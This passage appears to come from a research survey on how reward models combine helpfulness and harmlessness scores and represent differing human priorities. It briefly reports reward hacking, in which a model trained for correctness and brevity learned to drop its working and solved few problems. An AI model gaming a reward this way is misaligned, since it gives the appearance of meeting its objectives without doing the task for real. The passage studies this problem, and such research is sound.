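This person chooses K over J because J is below the threshold. A weighted sum gives the same result only if $0.2(1-\alpha) > 0.6\alpha$, which requires $\alpha < 0.25$. L and M are both acceptable, so the person chooses L. A weighted sum gives the same result only if $0.1\alpha > 0.4(1-\alpha)$, which requires $\alpha > 0.8$. No weight satisfies both conditions. Geometric mixing fails too, because it requires $\alpha$ below 0.27 for the first pair and above 0.77 for the second.

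The weighted sum fails here because of the harmlessness scale, not the addition. If we replace the harmlessness score with 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for the rest, weights of 0.4 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness reproduce every choice, because being acceptable adds 0.6 and a lead in helpfulness can add at most 0.4. This person's preferences therefore fit additive utility with a $v_2$ that jumps at the threshold, though not a weighted sum of the original scores.

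An experimenter can use this fix only if they know the threshold. It can't be learned from comparisons alone, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on score differences. Dai and colleagues therefore also asked crowdworkers whether each response was safe. They trained a cost model on these answers and the comparisons, so that positive costs mean "unsafe" and negative costs mean "safe".

### Adaptive penalties

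Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' training method, maximizes average helpfulness while trying to keep the average cost, as scored by the cost model, at or below a chosen level. The penalty weight on cost, $\lambda$, rises during training when the average cost is above that level and falls when it is below.

Dai and colleagues compared this adaptive method with seven fixed penalty weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100), using GPT-4 as the judge. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the adaptive method still did better on the two qualities combined.

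In theory, though, a fixed weighted sum can produce the same policy as the adaptive method. The adaptive method limits the average cost, and with unrestricted policies and a KL penalty, the best policy under such a limit is also the best policy for some fixed penalty weight, by the same kind of argument as for robust policies. A finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have found a fixed weight that worked as well. The adaptive method's advantage may be that it finds a suitable weight in a single run.

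A limit on the average also differs from a threshold for each response, because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues first aimed to make every response safe, but switched to limiting the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter goal.

### Making a sum behave like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the addition but change the scores. For each prompt and quality, they choose a reference score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ that counts as good enough. The combined reward is then

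$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the chance that people prefer the response to the reference on quality $i$. Adding the logarithms of these chances gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of each quality are independent, that product is the chance that people prefer the response to the reference on every quality.

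The paper illustrates the effect with a balanced response that has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities. It compares this with a lopsided response that has a 45% chance on one quality and a 99% chance on the other.

| Response | Sum of raw rewards, relative to the references | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% |
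| Lopsided | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 × 0.99 = 45% |

The raw sum is the same for both responses, while the transformed sum is higher for the balanced one. Each transformed term can approach zero but never exceed it, which limits how far a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on another.

This gives a smooth threshold. In the earlier example, the score $3r_1 + \log\sigma\big(20(r_2 - 0.5)\big)$ transforms only harmlessness. It ranks K above J (0.77 to 0.57) and L above M (1.97 to 1.80), so it reproduces both choices together, which no weighted sum could do.

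Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a language model with this reward, using reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on the raw rewards and kept the best, 0.6 on helpfulness. The transformed reward gave better results at every distance from the starting model. It also gave better results when they picked the best of up to 191 responses without training the model. The best raw weight in that test was 0.5.

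Part of the gain in training doesn't come from combining qualities. The transformation also helped with a single reward, because raising an already high score adds little to the transformed reward. This effect matters less in the comparison without training, so most of the gain there probably comes from the "and" rule. But the measure of success favored the method. An "and" rule rewards responses that do well on both qualities, and a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both.

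### Weights and scores that depend on context

ArmoRM's weights change from prompt to prompt, because a small network computes them from the prompt. There are 19 weights, and they add up to 1. Wang and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, argue that safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response and much less when someone wants help with a math problem. Nadaf points out that, because the weights change, no single direction inside the model represents its overall reward.

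On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Accuracy rose from 87.8% to 92.2% on safety and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning. But ArmoRM also learned from additional data, and the published results don't include a version that combines the same 19 scores with fixed weights, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from varying the weights.

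ArmoRM's overall score is still a weighted sum for any one prompt, so no weights would reproduce both choices if J, K, L and M all answered the same prompt. ArmoRM could reproduce both if J and K answered one prompt and L and M another, with a weight on helpfulness of 0.2 for the first prompt and 0.9 for the second.

Even with fixed weights, the qualities that affect the label can also differ from prompt to prompt. If two solutions to a math problem are equally harmless, the weight on harmlessness has no effect on the label. The weights need to vary only when people would trade one quality for another at different rates in different situations.

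Context can also change the scores instead of the weights. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) studies robots that work near people. A robot's distance from a stove matters a lot when the stove is hot but not when it is off, even though the person's concern for safety stays the same. The method therefore adjusts each feature, such as distance from the stove, to the situation and then adds the adjusted features with fixed weights. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of other methods with a tenth of the preference questions. However, the simulated people followed the same kind of sum, which gave the method an advantage.

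Participants in a 12-person study rated the adjusted features as closer to their own preferences than the unadjusted ones. They also differed in how they wanted context to matter. When asked how far a robot with a sharp utensil should stay from a person, six gave broadly the same answer, and the other six gave five variations.

For a language model, the equivalent would be a harmlessness score that depends on who is asking and why. Instructions for adjusting a morphine dose, for example, could score high in a hospital's system and low in a chatbot for teenagers. The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness could then stay the same in both settings.

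### Accurate on average, wrong when it matters

A training method that replaces a fixed weighted sum with another formula can perform better without describing how people weigh qualities any more accurately, because the new formula may be easier to optimize. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fixed sum steers training toward whichever qualities are easiest to improve, even when each separate reward is sound.

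Ranking existing responses avoids this complication. *FACES* (2026), a paper on emotional support conversations, compares four ways of combining five scores. With an equally weighted average, 11 responses in the top quarter (2.4%) were critical failures. With the geometric mean or either of two other nonlinear rules, none were. A top quarter with so few failures could still look good on average quality.

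A better formula doesn't guarantee better training, though. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model with rewards for both correctness and brevity. Under the usual ways of combining the two rewards, including taking the lower one, the model learned to give answers with no working. It solved only 14% to 22% of problems within four attempts, even though short, correct solutions existed. Lowering the weight on brevity could delay this collapse but didn't reliably prevent it.

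A weighted sum can predict most of a person's choices between pairs of responses and still select responses they find unacceptable. Suppose 5% of responses fall below someone's harmlessness threshold, regardless of helpfulness, and the person otherwise chooses the more helpful response. Exactly one response is below the threshold in 9.5% of random pairs. A sum that ignores harmlessness gets half of those pairs wrong and all the others right, so it predicts 95% of the person's choices. But if a developer uses that sum to pick the best of eight responses, 5% of the picks will be unacceptable. The person choosing from the same eight would almost never end up with an unacceptable response, because all eight would have to be below the threshold.

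The kind of data that Dai and colleagues collected could test this directly. The same people would need to judge helpfulness, harmlessness and overall preference on the same pairs, and mark each response as safe or unsafe. An experimenter could then fit the best weighted sum to the overall preferences and check how often it mispredicts pairs with exactly one unsafe response. If people use a weighted sum, these errors should be no more common than on other pairs with similar score gaps.

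## Are changes in human priorities changes of weights?

Even if each person does follow a weighted sum, a reweighting test also assumes that people in another country or decade would judge responses by the same qualities, only with different weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes the same assumption about individuals, as do the personalized rewards in the previous section. With two rewards, changing $\alpha$ by $\delta$ only adds $\delta\,(r_1 - r_2)$ to the reward, but real changes in priorities may add other terms. A change in who belongs to a group is also different from a change in one person's weights, even if everyone follows the same two rewards.

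### A group is not an average person

Take a pair in which the first response leads by 6 on $r_1$ and trails by 2 on $r_2$. For one person who gives $r_1$ a weight of 0.4, the mixed lead is $0.4 \times 6 - 0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, so that person prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(1.2) = 0.77$. Now take a group in which 40% of the members follow only $r_1$ and 60% follow only $r_2$. A label from a random member favors the first response with probability

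$$0.4\,\sigma(6) + 0.6\,\sigma(-2) = 0.47$$

The same 40% and 60% give opposite majority labels when they weight the rewards of one averaged person (a reward mixture) and when they are shares of a group (a population mixture). For the averaged person, a large enough lead on $r_1$ can always outweigh the deficit on $r_2$. In the group, the members who follow $r_1$ already choose the first response almost every time, so a larger lead adds hardly any votes.

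No other weight makes one person match this group on every pair. On the pair above, $\alpha = 0.24$ would give the group's 47%, but if the first response led by 2 on $r_1$ and trailed by 6 on $r_2$, matching the group's 35% would require $\alpha = 0.67$. The mismatch nearly vanishes when preferences are weak, because the logistic function is almost straight near zero. If the first pair's differences were 0.6 and −0.2 instead, the averaged person and the group would both prefer the first response 53% of the time.

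Changes in a group's composition also flip labels in a different pattern than changes in $\alpha$ do. Suppose every member picks the response that scores higher on their own reward, and the majority decides the label. When the share who follow $r_1$ grows from 40% to 60%, the majority changes on every pair where the two rewards disagree. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this flips half of all pairs, while moving $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 would flip only 13%. Growth from 10% to 40% changes no majority, but moving $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4 would flip 15%. A reweighting test can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the effect of new users joining.

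### What a single reward learns from a mixed group

Developers often pool everyone's labels and fit one reward to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what that reward represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but that the reward model can't see, such as who gave a label or which criterion that person was using. They prove that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count:

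$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a random label ranks $a$ above $b$. The Borda count is therefore a response's average chance of winning a comparison. DPO minimizes the same loss, so with an unrestricted policy it should learn the same ranking.

A Borda count depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of people rank response S first, T second and U last, while 40% rank T first, U second and S last. If the dataset contains only S and T, S wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If U is added, S still wins 60% of its comparisons, but T wins 40% against S and 100% against U, for an average of 70%. T now gets the highest reward, although nobody's priorities have changed.

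The Borda count also leaves out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information is extremely valuable. Mentioning the grants has the higher average benefit, but a reward fitted to everyone's labels gives a higher score to leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from pooled comparisons, since strong and weak preferences can produce identical comparisons. The Borda ranking does match the ranking by average benefit if people's disagreements behave like random noise that is the same for every response.

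HH-RLHF is a real case, because its labelers judged helpfulness in one part of the dataset and harmlessness in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each response. They estimated that the text alone could explain 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness part, 77% for the harmlessness part and 53% for the two combined. The reward model trained on both parts preferred the harmful response for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, compared with 4% for the one trained on harmlessness alone. Ranking responses by the low end of their predicted range reduced this from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

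Different ways of combining a mixed group's preferences can give different results. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, simulated voters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and had juries of 30 choose among responses. Juries from a single century usually picked the same response under all four voting rules tested, in seven of nine cases. Juries drawn from all three centuries did so on only one of three questions. On gender equality, the response that won most often under the Borda count differed from the one that most often had the most first-place votes. Predicting what a mixed population will choose therefore requires knowing the voting rule as well as everyone's weights.

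### Changes outside the two rewards

New priorities can involve a quality that neither reward measures. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One response offers comfort in the user's faith, and another secular reassurance. If the two are equally helpful and harmless, every value of $\alpha$ predicts an even split. But one population could nearly always choose the religious response and another the secular one.

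Missing qualities may be common. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) studied how evaluators' overall judgments depend on their scores for separate criteria, in settings such as peer review. The paper concludes that no function of the criteria scores, linear or not, could explain a large part of the variation in its real datasets. Some of that variation may be inconsistency, but some probably comes from qualities the criteria leave out.

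The meaning of a quality can also change. If people's idea of harmlessness changes from $r_2$ to $r_2'$ while $\alpha$ stays fixed, the reward changes by $(1-\alpha)(r_2' - r_2)$, which changing $\alpha$ generally can't reproduce. Freedman's simulation shows how easy it is to mistake a change in meaning for a change in weights. It scores every response on six moral qualities (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity), and keeps those scores the same in every century while the voters' weights differ.

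One of Freedman's questions is about witchcraft. A 16th-century villager and a person today might care equally about preventing harm but disagree about whether witches cause any. If the scores are fixed, this difference in belief has to appear as a difference in weights. Weights fitted to the simulated voters' choices ranked 86% to 91% of response pairs the same way as the true weights. But Freedman designed the voters to follow weighted sums and set their average weights by hand, so this result doesn't show that moral views really changed that way. Freedman notes that researchers have validated the six qualities across present-day populations, but not across time.

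The simulation also allows weights that the usual test excludes. The usual test keeps $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so nobody can come to value something they used to dislike. In the simulation, the average weight on equality is −1.0 among the 16th-century traditionalists and 1.2 among the 21st-century progressives.

Two models that are meant to measure the same quality may measure different things. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting examples of six qualities. They used each set of examples to find the direction inside a reward model that corresponds to each quality. The average cosine similarity between the two directions for a quality was 0.67, where 1 means the same direction. For repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions were partly opposite.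 Replacing one gold reward model with another of the same name may therefore change what is measured as well as how accurately it is measured.

Finally, weights may change only for some prompts. Suppose people's weight on helpfulness falls from 0.8 to 0.3 for questions about breaking into things, which make up 20% of prompts, and stays at 0.8 elsewhere. The average weight falls to 0.7. A test that used 0.7 for every prompt would leave the locked-car label unchanged, because that label flips only when the weight falls below 0.6. It would also flip labels on topics where nobody's priorities had changed.

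### How much do groups differ?

The 15,000-person survey by Zhang and colleagues allows a clean comparison between countries because everyone chose from the same set of responses, professionally translated where necessary. The responses varied along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on individual autonomy. On everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips, these dimensions accounted for little of the variation between countries, and people differed much more within each country than between countries. Moving a chatbot from France to Brazil might therefore change the mix of preferences little, at least for such requests, while a change in its users within France could matter more.

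The survey probably overstates how much individuals differ, though. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts covered these two dimensions, so a person's score on each dimension comes from about seven choices. Each choice is scored 0, 0.5 or 1, so if everyone picked at random among the three options, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15. Some of the spread between people is therefore due to chance rather than lasting differences in priorities.

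Two groups with different priorities can also produce similar labels if the responses in a dataset are too much alike. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values. When they asked a model to write four responses that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They then used a judge model to label response pairs according to one chosen value and trained language models on the labels. With ordinary samples, including PRISM's original responses from 21 models, training barely moved the models toward the chosen value. With the diverse responses, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

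*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it and focuses on topics where people's values conflict. But another problem with using it to compare groups is that only one person rated the responses to each prompt, so two groups' labels may differ because the groups asked about different things. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer global dataset on values, adds that PRISM leans heavily toward Western countries.

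These datasets compare people at one time, and there is less evidence on how the same people's preferences change. Son and colleagues simulated such changes partly with GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of survey answers from many countries, by treating differences between groups' opinions as changes over time. This tests whether a training method can follow a change, but doesn't measure how much raters' preferences change.

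### When the prompts and the labelers change too

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how reward models perform when moved from one real preference dataset to another. They were studying weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, but they also trained large reward models on each dataset's original labels as a reference. The table shows the accuracy of these reference models, built on Llama 8B, for three helpfulness datasets.

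| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On each dataset, the model trained on that dataset does best. Models trained on another dataset in the same category score 5.2 points lower on average across two model families and six datasets. The gap is 8.4 points for helpfulness datasets and about 2 points for harmlessness datasets.

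Weak labels make little difference by comparison. They add 1.2 points to the average gap with ordinary training and 0.2 with ANCHOR, Le and colleagues' method. ANCHOR penalizes changes to the large model's internal representations, which keeps it closer to its starting point. Stopping early also helped in one setup. When the large Llama model learned from weak HelpSteer3 labels, its lead over the small one on Anthropic's data was 1.5 points with ordinary training, 3.8 with early stopping and 8.2 with ANCHOR. Staying close to the starting model can therefore help when the data really change, as well as in simulated tests.

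The 5.2-point loss can't be attributed to different priorities alone, because the datasets also differ in text length and in how they were labeled. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens and preferred responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. People gave graded preferences for HelpSteer3 and chose between two responses for Anthropic's data, while GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback. Le and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these causes.

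Fitting weights separately to two datasets has the same difficulty. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear preference models to HH-RLHF and to SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. The feature with the largest coefficient was educational content for HH-RLHF and conveying surprise for SHP. This could mean that Reddit users value surprise more than Anthropic's workers do, or just that surprise distinguishes good Reddit comments from bad ones.

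### A direct test

To learn whether weights explain a difference between two groups, an experimenter needs both groups to label the same response pairs. For pair $i$, let $D_i$ be the share of group 1 that prefers the first response minus the share of group 2 that does. The experimenter keeps the reward models fixed and fits the following model to some of the pairs:

$$P_g(i) = \sigma\big(k_g\,(h_i + w_g \cdot \Delta_i)\big)$$

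$P_g(i)$ is the predicted share of group $g$ that prefers the first response, and $\Delta_i$ lists the differences between the two responses on each reward. The weights $w_g$ represent the group's priorities. The multiplier $k_g$ allows one group to be more consistent than the other, which isn't a difference in priorities. The term $h_i$ covers whatever both groups value but the gold models don't capture, and it can come from a reward model trained on both groups' labels. Without $h_i$, a flaw in the gold models could distort both sets of weights.

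The model's predicted difference is $\hat D_i = P_1(i) - P_2(i)$. On the remaining pairs, the share of the real difference that it explains is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\overline{(D_i - \hat D_i)^2} - v}{\overline{D_i^2} - v}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs, and $v$ is the part of $\overline{D_i^2}$ that comes from having a limited number of labelers. If ten people in each group label every pair and opinion is close to evenly split, $v$ is about 0.05. Suppose $\overline{D_i^2}$ is 0.08 and the average squared error is 0.06. Then $E = 1 - 0.01/0.03$, or 67%. Without subtracting $v$, $E$ would be 25%. The experimenter should also fit the model with the same weights for both groups, letting only $k_g$ differ. The increase in $E$ when each group has its own weights is the part that a change of weights explains.

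This is a stricter standard than matching a population's overall opinions. Zollo and colleagues built simulated users that follow weighted sums, and these users scored 0.839 out of 1 for similarity to US survey answers. But that doesn't show that weights explain why one group answers differently from another.

If $E$ is low, the next step is to give each group a distribution of weights in place of a single set. The group in the first example, with 40% following one reward and 60% the other, would fail the test with a single set of weights but pass this version. If a large difference still remains, its pattern suggests the cause:

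| Pattern in the remaining difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| It disappears when each group's own ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness replace the reward scores | The qualities mean different things to the two groups |
| It persists with those ratings, but other features of the text predict it | The rewards leave out a quality |
| Weights fitted on some topics fail on others | Priorities differ only for some prompts |

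One check requires no fitting. If one response in a pair scores higher on every reward, nobody with positive weights should tend to prefer the other, and neither should any mixture of such people. If the majority of a group clearly prefers the lower-scoring response in many such pairs, positive weights on these rewards alone cannot explain the group's preferences.

The experimenter shouldn't discard extreme disagreements before running the test. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) gives less weight to a minority group's labels when they strongly contradict a global reward model, on the assumption that large disagreements are more likely to be errors. That may make training more stable, but labels would also contradict the global model if it missed a quality the group cares about. The experimenter can distinguish errors from missing qualities by collecting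 repeated labels on the same pair, since random errors won't keep favoring the same response.

Existing data only partly suit the test. Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released with their survey, has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people labeled the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Splitting ten labelers into two groups of five raises $v$ to 0.1, so the estimate would need many pairs. Some countries have far more data on prompts that participants wrote themselves, and *PLURAL* counts 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, but the prompts differ between the two countries. The survey has about 5,000 answers per prompt, which makes $v$ tiny even for small groups. Its 60 prompts are enough to fit a few weights but too few to train the shared term $h_i$.

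### The closest existing experiment

Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test on individuals. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part, $w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$, and applied them to a small set of rewards learned from the labels. After fitting, they set every $\delta_u$ to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on new pairs. If users differ in their weights, removing the personal part should lower accuracy.

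Personal weights made no measurable difference for 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 pairs each, changing accuracy by −0.07 percentage points with an uncertainty of 0.19. The shared weights raised accuracy about 3 points above the original reward model's. When Eldagla and colleagues estimated personal weights for 60 new users from five pairs each, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than a random other user's weights did.

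The method can find differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction, and accuracy along that direction rose from 54% to about 83%. In a fully simulated population with strongly conflicting tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. So Community Alignment and PRISM probably don't contain differences in weights this large, but the experiment doesn't rule out smaller ones. It also can't detect differences that the frozen reward model's internal representation doesn't capture.

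The experiment also corrects earlier evidence for personal weights. LoRe, one of the weighted-sum methods in the previous section's PRISM comparison, was originally reported to be much more accurate. Eldagla and colleagues traced this to a formatting error in its released code, which put brackets and quotation marks around rejected responses but not preferred ones, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, close to the 60% in that comparison.

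Community Alignment users may still differ as groups. Weights fitted to one user's 225 pairs are noisy, so a small difference between, say, religious and secular users would be hard to see in individual users' weights. Dividing the same 200 users into two equal groups would provide about 22,500 pairs for fitting each group's weights, enough to detect a much smaller difference.
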